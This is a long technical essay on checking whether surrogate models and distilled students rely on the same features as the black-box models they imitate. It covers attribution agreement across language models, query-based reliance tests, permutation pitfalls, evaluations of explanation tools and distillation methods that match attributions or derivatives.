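Researchers with full access to an open model can examine its internals instead of deleting parts of its input. They often measure attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word piece when it processes a new one. Chlenski and colleagues found that the five open models they could inspect had very similar attention patterns on BoolQ, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers matched the other models' poorly, attended to much the same words.

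One model's attention barely predicted another's attributions, with a median $r^2$ of 0.002. One reason is that attention is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence favours "true" or "false". When the researchers ignored the direction of the effects, the figure rose to about 0.20, but for passage sentences alone it was at best between 0.12 and 0.14. Attention therefore provides a little information about how much a sentence matters.

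*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* reports a similar but smaller contrast. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.77 for attention and 0.48 to 0.63 for three estimates of influence. Similar attention is therefore poor evidence that two models rely on the same parts of a text.

Deleting a sentence and measuring how far the model's final internal state moves gives a better internal measurement than attention. For passage sentences, the size of this movement in one model explained 42.5% of the variance in the size of another model's attributions, far more than attention did. However, it does not capture the direction.

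### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

Average scores are of limited use to someone who wants to explain a particular answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore looked for prompts on which an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, would be a good surrogate for GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by support, which measures how strongly Qwen's answer depends on a single passage sentence. If $\operatorname{sign}(\ell)$ is +1 for "true" and −1 for "false", support is the largest value of

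$$\Delta\ell(x,i)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(x)\big)$$

among the passage sentences. Computing it requires no access to GPT-4o.

Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence for 82% of prompts in the third with the most support, and for 47% of the rest. In the high-support third, a random guess would have matched GPT-4o's top sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time, so part of Qwen's success comes from easy cases. Results were similar for five other hosted models, with matches of 76% to 86% in the top third and 43% to 53% elsewhere.

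Agreement was no higher when Qwen was confident. Its top sentence matched a typical hosted model's on 57% of the prompts where it was most confident, compared with 61% of the rest. A model can assign high confidence to an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence. This is common when the answer is "false", because the passage may never mention what the question claims.

Qwen answered "true" to most of the high-support prompts, and the method worked much worse for "false". The method is also unreliable for explaining mistakes that the surrogate doesn't make. When a hosted model such as GPT-4o was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even on high-support prompts.

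### Models that hide their probabilities

Chlenski and colleagues could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families because these models don't give users log-probabilities. The newest OpenAI model in the study is GPT-4.1, several generations behind the company's current models. The study's figures may not apply to Claude or to OpenAI's current models.

An auditor could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this takes many queries. If a model gives its less likely answer 1% of the time, 1,000 repetitions give an estimate of the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.32. A BoolQ prompt has about eight segments to delete, so one prompt would take roughly 9,000 queries. If a model's log-odds are near 30, as GPT-4.1's sometimes are, the less likely answer would almost never appear.

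## Testing a surrogate's features by changing the black box's inputs

An auditor who can query the black box freely can test whether it relies on a feature by changing that input, holding the others fixed and seeing whether the output changes. This is how we defined feature reliance, so she doesn't have to infer it from attributions. An auditor who has only a file of old decisions has to look for applicants who differ in that input but match on the others. If the file also lacks some of the black box's inputs, she may learn only that an input is missing.

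### The test with free queries

The test has three steps:

1. For each feature the surrogate names, change its value in a random sample of applications, hold everything else fixed, and compare the black box's response with the surrogate's.
2. Do the same for each feature the surrogate omits. The surrogate can't respond to these, so any response from the black box reveals an omission.
3. Change features in pairs to look for interactions.

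The auditor should try several new values taken from other applicants. A black box that penalises debts above 20,000 won't change its output if she raises a debt from 5,000 to 10,000.

Suppose the black box refuses anyone with a late payment or a court judgment, while the surrogate refuses anyone with a late payment or a prepaid phone. The bank has 1,000 applications:

| Late payment | Judgment | Prepaid phone | Applicants | Black box | Surrogate |
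|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 60 | refuses | refuses |
| yes | no | no | 100 | refuses | refuses |
| no | yes | yes | 40 | refuses | refuses |
| no | yes | no | 25 | refuses | approves |
| no | no | yes | 25 | approves | refuses |
| no | no | no | 750 | approves | approves |

The models disagree on 50 applicants, so prediction fidelity is 95%. The auditor then reverses one feature at a time for all 1,000 and counts the decisions that change:

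| Feature reversed | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 875 | 875 |
| Prepaid phone | 0 | 840 |
| Court judgment | 840 | 0 |

The surrogate correctly uses late payments, but it also uses a feature the black box doesn't rely on and omits one the black box does rely on. The certificate described earlier could not have detected the omission.

In practice she needs far fewer queries. If the black box always gives the same output for the same input, a single decision that changes when she changes the feature proves that the black box relies on it. If the change makes no difference to 300 randomly chosen applicants, she can't conclude that the black box ignores the feature, but she can be 95% confident that the change would alter fewer than 1% of decisions.

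The 60 applicants in the first row show why pairs matter, because removing either the late payment or the judgment leaves them refused, as in the earlier leave-one-out example. With refusals scored as 1, the interaction between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})-f(x_{\setminus j})+f(x_{\setminus ij}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the application without item $i$. For the late payment and the judgment, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the black box. In the surrogate it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, because the prepaid phone still causes a refusal.

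The number of pairs to test grows quickly, from 435 for 30 features to 44,850 for 300. An auditor can run fewer tests by first replacing all the omitted features at once with another applicant's values, which is a rough version of the elimination test that Sullivan describes. If the output changes, she can halve the group and try again. Finding one relevant feature among 300 takes about nine rounds. Two changes can cancel each other out, so she should repeat the test with values from several applicants.

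### An audit of models with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. They used records from the International Stroke Trial to train eight models that predicted patients' outcomes at six months from 25 clinical inputs. The models included logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

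- **Subgroup:** the copy understated the risk of patients who met two or three conditions, by 1 unit of log-odds.
- **Reversal:** an established risk factor, such as age, had the opposite of its original effect.
- **Step:** the predicted risk jumped up or down by 1 unit at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It examined each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. Its only tool let it run code that could request predictions. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem but left out that someone had planted problems in the models.

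GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, which had the weakest of the planted reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 24 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had written it to look for these three kinds of flaw and given it a list of established risk factors.

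Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% were false alarms, meaning that they failed a test set in advance. Most of these were real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. An auditor can deal with false alarms by checking each report with further queries to the model, which don't require patient outcomes.

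GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model. Liu and Yang compared these with surrogates that an analyst had fitted to the black box's outputs on the training patients:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Average R squared | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Average error in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| Number of terms | 128 (median) | 42 |

The language model's surrogates were more accurate but three times as long, and a clinician would struggle to take in 128 terms quickly. Liu and Yang scored the surrogates on predictions, so the scores don't measure whether the terms match the features each model relies on.

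The analyst's results illustrate how little prediction fidelity can reveal. Six of the eight logistic regressions had a planted flaw, and the surrogate had no term for a sudden step and only two for interactions. Its R squared was still at least 0.968 for all eight.

Access to the models' internals helped little. For the two unaltered neural networks, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had an average R squared of 0.951 when it could read the weights and 0.947 when it couldn't. But the flaws were large and their kinds had been announced, so the study doesn't show how well a language model would find an unexpected one.

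### Inputs that may never occur

Changing one feature at a time can produce combinations of features that no real person has. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column can mark men as pregnant, which forces the model to extrapolate.

To demonstrate the problem, they trained random forests on 200 points. The outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The forests' predictions mostly followed $x_1$ where there was plenty of data. Hardly any points had one feature high and the other low, and in those regions the predictions also depended on $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many points into those regions, which makes $x_2$ look important.

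The forests rely on $x_2$ by our definition, so the test is right about them. But the test doesn't show that $x_2$ affects the outcome or matters much for realistic cases.

Such effects can be absurdly large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to house prices in Boston. For a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, the model predicted 6.0, but the SHAP attribution for property tax was 448. The calculation had combined feature values that don't occur together, and one of the resulting predictions was −1,000. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and can't predict a price outside their range.

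Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation, described earlier, as one alternative. It avoids impossible inputs such as pregnant men, but it gives a feature less importance when the feature has a close proxy. In a linear model with two Gaussian features, a correlation of 0.99 cuts a feature's importance to 2% of what it would be with no correlation, and an exact proxy cuts it to zero. Conditional permutation therefore can't show whether the model uses a feature or its exact proxy, which is often what an auditor most wants to know.

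Borgonovo and colleagues use another method to try to make replacements realistic. They use the ranks of each feature's values to convert it to a normal distribution, then predict the feature being replaced from the others. They shuffle the prediction errors between cases, add them to the predictions, and convert the results back to the original scale. The new values stay within the observed range. They also follow the data distribution if correlations on the converted scale capture all the dependence between features.

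In the Boston regression, the importance of a zoning feature was about 220 with ordinary shuffling but 0.72 with this method. A second method, which replaces the feature with a synthetic copy called a knockoff, gave 54. Both methods are meant to produce realistic values, yet their results differ by a factor of 75. An auditor who reports such a number should say exactly how she chose the replacements.

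She should also state which question she is asking, because each one calls for a different change:

| Question | Suitable change |
|---|---|
| Does the black box rely on the feature at all? | Any value it accepts |
| How much does the feature matter for present applicants, beyond what the others convey? | Values that fit the applicant's other features |
| What would happen if this customer acted on the explanation? | The changes she could make, with their effects on her other features |

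Some inputs that seem unrealistic could still occur. Nobody can be a pregnant man, but someone with a late payment can have a phone contract, even if the bank has never had such an applicant. If a customer with a late payment believed the surrogate and switched to a contract, the black box's response to that combination would matter to her.

### Tests of explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess (2023) applied similar tests to credit models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, written for FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation. They selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom one of their models would have refused. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools then listed the four features that contributed most to each refusal.

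In one test, Blattner and Spiess looked for other applicants with similar values of those four features and checked whether the model accepted them. In another, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how much her predicted risk of default fell. For comparison, they also changed four random features, and the features most closely correlated with the four named ones. The table shows average results for the complex models, some of which used hundreds of features.

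| Source of the four features | Similar applicants accepted | Change in predicted risk | Accepted after the change | Larger effect than correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% | 100% of comparisons |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% | 56% of comparisons |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% | – |

The comparison with correlated features is the most informative because it tests whether a tool has picked the right feature from a group of similar ones. SHAP passed whenever it ranked features by their positive values, while LIME did little better than chance.

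The comparison isn't entirely fair to LIME. Two of its three entries ranked features by absolute size, so they could include features that had lowered the applicant's risk. The SHAP entries that ranked features this way also performed worse, with roughly a fifth of similar applicants accepted. For a logistic regression with far fewer features, changing the features LIME selected lowered the predicted risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for SHAP.

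The similar-applicants test is a weak check for proxies. In the example with 1,000 applications, the black box refuses 80% of applicants with prepaid phones, compared with 22.5% of all applicants. An explanation based on phone type would therefore do well on this test. Changing the phone type in the inputs would reveal the error, because no decision would change.

Even with the best tool, changing the features it identified rarely reversed a refusal. Blattner and Spiess suggest that this is because each feature has a small weight in a complex model and is usually correlated with others. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, warns against assuming that a single feature from a correlated group is the only driver. The researchers didn't know which features mattered most, so they could compare the tools but not measure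 how often any tool was right.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, likewise tested explanations without knowing the correct ones. They used metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks whether a program's outputs change as they should when its inputs change. They applied SHAP and LIME to 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 models of wine quality. The models within each group were about equally accurate.

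| Expected result | How often it failed |
|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature has more effect than changing the bottom one | 6% for houses, 20–26% for wine |
| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1–2% for houses, 14% for wine |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 66–76% |
| Changing a feature rated irrelevant affects neither the prediction nor the explanation | 26–33% |
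| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 33–70% |

The third result matters most for comparing a surrogate with a black box. When two models' explanations named different top features, the models' sensitivity to those features usually didn't differ in the way the explanations implied. An auditor who finds such a difference should therefore confirm it with queries before blaming the surrogate. This result mostly concerns SHAP, because LIME gave nearly all the models the same top feature.

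The last two failure rates are harder to interpret because even a correct attribution can fail those tests. The researchers moved every feature by the same fixed amount, so moving a feature that started at its average could change the output even though its attribution was correctly zero. Making the same change in both models and comparing their responses is safer than comparing either model's response with its attributions.

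### When only old decisions are available

An auditor who can't query the black box can look for cases where a feature and its proxy disagree. In the example above, 50 applicants have a court judgment or a prepaid phone but not both. The surrogate matches the black box on 95% of all applicants but on none of these 50. Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs used to test image classifiers, was built to include similar mismatches, such as waterbirds on land.

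In real data, other features also affect the decision, so the result is rarely this clear. The auditor can fit two surrogates that are identical except that one uses judgments and the other phones. Whenever their decisions differ, exactly one matches the black box. If neither feature were related to the black box's decisions in those cases, each surrogate would match it about half the time.

The number of cases she needs depends on how consistently the black box follows one feature. If it follows judgments in 80% of mismatched cases, 16 cases give her about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level, one-sided). If it follows them in only 60%, she needs about 150 cases for the same chance.

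Close proxies make these cases scarce. If a share $p$ of applicants have each of two yes-or-no features, and the features have a correlation of $r$, the share of applicants with exactly one of them is

$$2p(1-p)(1-r).$$

With $p=0.2$, the auditor needs roughly the following numbers of applications:

| Correlation | Mismatched applicants | Total needed for 16 | Total needed for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
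| 0.9 | 3.2% | 500 | 4,700 |
| 0.99 | 0.32% | 5,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.032% | 50,000 | 470,000 |

A clear result is strong evidence against the surrogate that uses phones, but it doesn't prove that the black box relies on judgments. The black box may rely on a third feature that is more closely related to judgments than to phones.

Old data can be enough when they contain all the inputs and no proxy is too close to the feature it stands in for. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fitted transparent surrogates to recorded scores from two policing models whose features were public. One model scored the risk that a person stopped by the police had a weapon, giving 3 points for one feature and 1 point each for two others. The surrogate recovered all three weights and gave zero to the remaining features. For the other model, a Chicago police score, the study deliberately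 included eight features that the police said the model didn't use, such as race and sex. The surrogate gave these no importance, even though they helped a separate model predict real outcomes.

An auditor can also check whether a surrogate is less faithful for some groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure the largest shortfall from the average,

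$$\Delta=\max_j\,(F-F_j),$$

where $F$ is prediction fidelity for everyone and $F_j$ is prediction fidelity for group $j$. They tested local and global surrogates on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

The shortfalls were largest for a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. For the worst-served racial group, fidelity was below average by 21.4 percentage points for LIME, 13.5 for a global surrogate made of additive curves, and 11.5 for a decision tree. On the other datasets, no shortfall exceeded 6.9 points, and many were below 1. SHAP had no shortfall when it used every feature, because its attributions then add up exactly to the black box's output. Restricting SHAP or LIME to fewer features tended to widen the gaps between groups.

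Such a gap can hide discrimination. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and the black box refuses 30% of women and 20% of men. The surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it approves some of the women the black box refuses, so it refuses only 22% of women. Its fidelity is 96%, but the difference in refusal rates shrinks from 10 points to 2. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this difference always changes between the two models by exactly the surrogate's average error for one group minus its average error for the other.

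An auditor can use a shortfall for one group to decide where to look for mismatched cases and, if she later gains access to the black box, where to focus her queries. The shortfall doesn't show which feature is wrong, since the surrogate may have too few terms to describe that group.

### When some inputs are missing

These comparisons are all unreliable if the black box uses inputs that the auditor doesn't have, as in the COMPAS dispute. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this situation that uses the recorded scores, the real outcomes and whatever features are available, without querying the black box.

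The auditor trains two models on the same features, one to predict the black box's score and the other to predict the real outcome, such as whether a defendant was arrested again. If a missing feature affects the score and helps predict the outcome, both models should tend to make errors on the same people. She therefore checks whether their errors are positively correlated.

For COMPAS, the correlation was positive, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.13, and two rank-based measures gave similar results. Tan and colleagues concluded that ProPublica's data probably lack important features, which is consistent with Rudin and colleagues' later count of missing questionnaire items.

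Tan and colleagues found little sign that a shortage of data also made COMPAS hard to imitate. None of their models, including a random forest, had a typical error below 2 points on the ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it to just 2.1.

For loans from LendingClub, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero, so there was no sign of missing features. The surrogates were still far from perfect copies, with typical errors of about 2.5 points on a scale from 2 to 36, even with a random forest.

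The test can wrongly indicate that a feature is missing. Tan and colleagues used the same kind of model for the scores and the outcomes, so the two models' errors might also coincide because of an interaction that neither could represent. The test also can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome. For example, if a lender's model penalised applicants for their nationality, and nationality had nothing to do with repayment, a dataset without nationality could pass the test.

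## Training a surrogate to rely on the same features

An audit can show that a surrogate uses prepaid phones where the black box uses late payments, but to fix the surrogate, the analyst has to change what its training rewards. Most research on this problem comes from distillation, in which a small neural network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Like a surrogate, the student imitates another model, but it is seldom simple enough to interpret.

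### The ordinary distillation loss

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$, its probability is

$$p_j(x;\tau)=\frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 4 they become 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, which gives the student more information about the less likely classes. With $f$ as the teacher and $g$ as the student, the loss is

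$$L_{KD}=-\tau^2\sum_j p^f_j(x;\tau)\,\log p^g_j(x;\tau).$$

The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the training signal about the same size at every temperature, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) explains. People who want an accurate student often add a second term for the true labels, but a surrogate doesn't need one.

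The loss depends only on outputs, so if phones and late payments coincide in every training case, a student that relies on phones has the same loss as one that relies on late payments.

### Students that learn a different function

Students often fail to copy even the outputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so that a perfect copy was possible. When small networks were trained on many handwritten characters, student and teacher chose the same class for over 99% of test images. When larger networks were trained on photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, and some students were more accurate than their teachers.

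Part of this agreement arose because accurate models agree whenever they are both right, not because the students copied the teacher. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

Stanton and colleagues considered two main explanations for why a student might not match its teacher. The training images might not have been enough to determine the teacher's function, or the training procedure might have failed to find a student that matched the teacher even on those images. The second turned out to be the bigger problem. In one experiment, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the researchers started the student's weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's, but not when they started them 25% of the way.

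The prepaid-phone problem is of the first kind, so better optimisation wouldn't solve it. Stanton and colleagues also didn't measure which parts of an image the students relied on. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing the image generator SDXL with a faster student. The distance between the student's and teacher's outputs did not predict the distance between their derivatives, which measure how outputs respond to small changes in the input.

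Studies of students' internal features give mixed evidence. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) reports that students activated about 60 features per image, close to the teacher's 59, while networks trained without a teacher activated 71. However, a student can activate a similar number of features without activating the same ones. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the features directly and found low alignment, even when student and teacher had started from identical weights.

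### A penalty on different attributions

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, add a term to the loss that compares the two models' attributions. Their method, explanation-enhanced distillation or e²KD, minimises

$$L=L_{KD}+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(E(f,x),\,E(g,x)\big)\Big),$$

where $E(f,x)$ and $E(g,x)$ are attribution maps for the class that the teacher predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the bank example, suppose the teacher's attributions for late payments and phones are (1, 0). A student with attributions (0, 1) pays the full penalty $\lambda$, and one that divides the credit equally pays $0.29\lambda$. The penalty therefore distinguishes students that the distillation loss treats as equal.

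For ordinary image networks, the maps come from Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer made up of many small grids of numbers called channels. Grad-CAM computes the average derivative of the class score with respect to each channel, multiplies each channel by its average, adds up the results, and sets negative values to zero. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the student's weights to make its map more like the teacher's.

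The penalty helped most when data were scarce. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised agreement from 55.5% to 61.7% with 50 training images per class, but only from 81.2% to 81.6% with the full training set.

Recomputing the teacher's map for every cropped or flipped copy of an image takes a lot of compute, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried computing each map once and cropping or flipping it along with the image. With 50 images per class and another teacher, this gave 41.7% agreement, compared with 40.2% for ordinary distillation with a fresh teacher output for every copy. With the full training set, reusing the maps gave 76.4% agreement, compared with 78.8% for ordinary distillation.

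### The Waterbirds experiment

Agreement on ordinary test images can't show whether a student has learned the teacher's features. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. They took their teacher from earlier work, which had guided it to use the bird and ignore the background. They trained the students only on the matched images, then tested them on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

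| Student network | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, e²KD | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, e²KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 55.5% | 64.4% | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| EfficientNet | 59.0% | 68.7% | 27.5% | 37.8% |
| MobileNet | 57.0% | 68.2% | 22.3% | 36.0% |
| ShuffleNet | 57.1% | 68.6% | 23.1% | 37.0% |

With two classes, guessing would give 50% accuracy. On the reversed images, the bird and the background always indicate opposite answers, so a student that used only the bird would score 100% and one that used only the background would score 0%. The student with 20.5% accuracy therefore gave the answer indicated by the background on 79.5% of the images. The penalty reduced this share, but the e²KD students still gave the background's answer on 62% to 68% of images.

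The teacher wasn't a pure bird detector either. Its accuracy was 99.0% on matched images but 61.2% on reversed ones, so it went with the background on 38.8% of them. A student can therefore agree with it by making the same mistake. If $A$ is the agreement and $t$ and $a$ are the accuracies of teacher and student on the same images, the share on which both follow the bird is

$$\frac{A+t+a-1}{2}.$$

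The teacher and the ordinary ConvNeXt student both followed the bird on 18.6% of images and both followed the background on another 36.9%, so two thirds of their agreement came from following the background. Of the images on which the teacher followed the bird, the ordinary students also did so on 30% to 39%, and the e²KD students on 47% to 55%. This measures the improvement more clearly than agreement does, and it shows that students trained with the penalty reproduced only about half of the teacher's bird-based answers.

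The comparison slightly favours e²KD, because the researchers tried more settings for it and chose the best ones using validation images that included reversed pairs. An analyst whose data contain no mismatched cases couldn't tune $\lambda$ that way. Still, all four networks improved by similar amounts, and the test measures the students' decisions rather than the maps the penalty acts on.

### Matching derivatives

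The other remedy compares the two models' derivatives. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, add them to the loss:

$$L=\sum_i\Big[\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla f(x_i)-\nabla g(x_i)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ lists the derivative with respect to every feature. The paper's own version for simple functions weights the two terms equally.

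Suppose the black box is $f=x_1$, the surrogate is $g=ax_1+(1-a)x_2$, and $x_1=x_2$ for every applicant in the data. The prediction term is zero for every $a$. The gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(a,1-a)$, so the derivative term is $2\lambda(1-a)^2$. Only the correct surrogate, $a=1$, minimises the loss, even though the data don't distinguish the features. The analyst should standardise the features first, because the derivative with respect to income is a thousand times smaller if income is in pounds instead of thousands of pounds.

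A model with many outputs has a gradient for each one, and together these form a matrix called the Jacobian. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, computing it takes 1,000 backward passes through the network. Czarnecki and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random vector $v$ of length 1, combining the outputs into the single number $v\cdot f(x)$, and matching only the gradient of that number. With $k$ outputs and Jacobians $J_f$ and $J_g$,

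$$E_v\big\|(J_f-J_g)^{\top}v\big\|^2=\frac1k\,\big\|J_f-J_g\big\|^2,$$

where the norm on the right adds up the squares of all the entries. One backward pass per model therefore gives the right penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

In tests on networks that play three Atari games, students trained with derivative matching predicted their teachers' actions better than ordinary students did, especially with little training data, although the gain was small on Pong. Derivative matching also reduced the error on six of seven mathematical test functions. The exception was an extremely bumpy function, for which slopes at a few points gave little information about the rest.

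Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, show that ordinary distillation on noisy inputs does nearly the same thing. If $\xi$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, then for one output

$$E_\xi\big(f(x+\xi)-g(x+\xi)\big)^2\approx\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2\big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla g(x)\big\|^2.$$

The approximation leaves out a term that depends on curvature, which is zero if the models already agree at $x$ or if both are linear over the range of the noise. In the example with $x_1=x_2$, noise makes the two features differ, and the expected error becomes $2\sigma^2(1-a)^2$. An analyst can therefore get much of the benefit of derivative matching by querying the black box on noisy copies of the inputs, without access to its gradients.

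Adding noise to the inputs works less well for images. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that most random changes to an image make it unrealistic and so provide little information, and Stanton and colleagues found that noisy inputs made students agree with their teachers less. When features are proxies for each other, however, as late payments and phones are, the unrealistic changes are the useful ones because they separate those features. Noise is more promising for a loan model with thirty features than for an image model that takes thousands of pixels.

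Training on altered inputs can also help for reasons largely unrelated to matching derivatives. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) added noise to the input text of small language models and their teachers during the first part of training, which made the students better at predicting ordinary text. But about 90% of the gain remained when only the teacher's input was noisy. A student can't learn how the teacher's output responds to altered input that the student never receives, so this improvement isn't evidence that the models rely on the same words.

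### A surrogate for graph networks

Few studies check both predictions and explanations after training a surrogate. Chen, Ni and colleagues do so in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, which studies networks whose inputs are graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Explanation tools for these networks usually give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and search for a few edges that preserve the prediction. The networks were trained only on whole edges, so their predictions can be erratic when edges have fractional weights.

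Chen and colleagues build a surrogate that can handle fractional edge weights. They run an explanation tool on the original network, then make copies of the training graphs, giving high random weights to the edges the tool selected and low ones to the rest. They train the surrogate on both the original graphs and the copies, explain the surrogate, and repeat the process up to three times with fewer selected edges. They train on the true labels and don't penalize attributions. The table compares the final surrogate with the original network on one synthetic and two molecular datasets.

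| | BA-2motifs (synthetic) | MUTAG | Fluoride-carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction agreement | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Agreement expected from accuracy alone | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Overlap between the most important edges | 89.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

The second row is a useful chance baseline for the predictions, but the paper gives no such baseline for the edges. If each list contained half of all edges, two random lists would overlap by 50% on average.

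The overlap on MUTAG also seems to vary widely between molecules. Chen and colleagues report the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either list, which averaged 72.6%. If two lists of equal length overlapped by 76.8% on every molecule, this average would be 62%. The higher average is possible only if the lists match almost completely for many molecules and very little for others.

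Chen and colleagues also prove that the two models share an explanation if both are nearly as accurate as possible and the task has a unique explanation. The second condition assumes there are no proxies. If late payments and prepaid phones each determine the label, there are two valid explanations, and the theorem does not apply.

Their results suggest that the surrogate may rely on different features from the network it was meant to explain. On MUTAG, the original network could classify molecules correctly even with low weights on the supposedly important edges, and the researchers think it may rely on irrelevant background structure. The surrogate was better at classifying molecules from the important edges alone. That may make it a better classifier, but if the original relies on the background, a faithful surrogate should too. Similarly, the method's higher scores against known chemical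 groups show that its explanations fit the chemistry better, but are not evidence of a better fit to the original network.

### Giving the attributions to the surrogate

Researchers have extended attribution penalties to other kinds of model. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) trains a small network to estimate distances from radar and camera data, using a Grad-CAM penalty like e²KD's. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) trains copies of graph networks to rank nodes in the same order as the original's explanations, instead of matching the exact scores. The purpose is to steal the original model, so a company that publishes faithful attributions may be helping competitors copy its model.

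Another approach gives the surrogate the black box's attributions as input. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (*Learning to Explain*, 2025) built ProtoSurE, a readable surrogate for language models that classify texts. ProtoSurE compares each sentence with typical sentences from the training data, such as one about a clean hotel room, and adds up the results. To direct the surrogate to the right words, the researchers compute each word piece's attribution in the language model, scale the attributions to add up to 1 within a sentence, and add them to the scores that determine the surrogate's attention.

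The surrogate matched the language models' classifications 89.6% of the time on average. It also ranked first overall, ahead of SHAP and three other methods, on tests that remove sentences and measure the effect on the language model. But the attributions probably contribute little to these results. A word piece with a tenth of its sentence's attribution is boosted by a factor of only $e^{0.1}$, an increase of about 11%, before the attention weights are normalised. ProtoSurE's explanations are also about which sentences matter most, and scaling the attributions separately for each sentence removes that information.

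*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) gave student translation models the teacher's attribution maps, and for two attribution methods the students' translations came much closer to the teacher's. However, the students also received the maps at test time, and because the maps were computed from the teacher's finished translation, they could contain clues about its wording. The gain therefore doesn't show that a student without the maps would rely on the same words as the teacher.

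### Black boxes and surrogates without gradients

Attribution penalties and derivative matching are easiest when the analyst can compute gradients in both models. If she can only query the black box, she can estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time. For 300 features and ten thousand applications, that takes three million extra queries. A random direction $u$ is cheaper, because

$$\frac{f(x+hu)-f(x)}{h}\approx u\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

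for a small step $h$. This needs only one extra query per application, though each estimate says less about any single feature.

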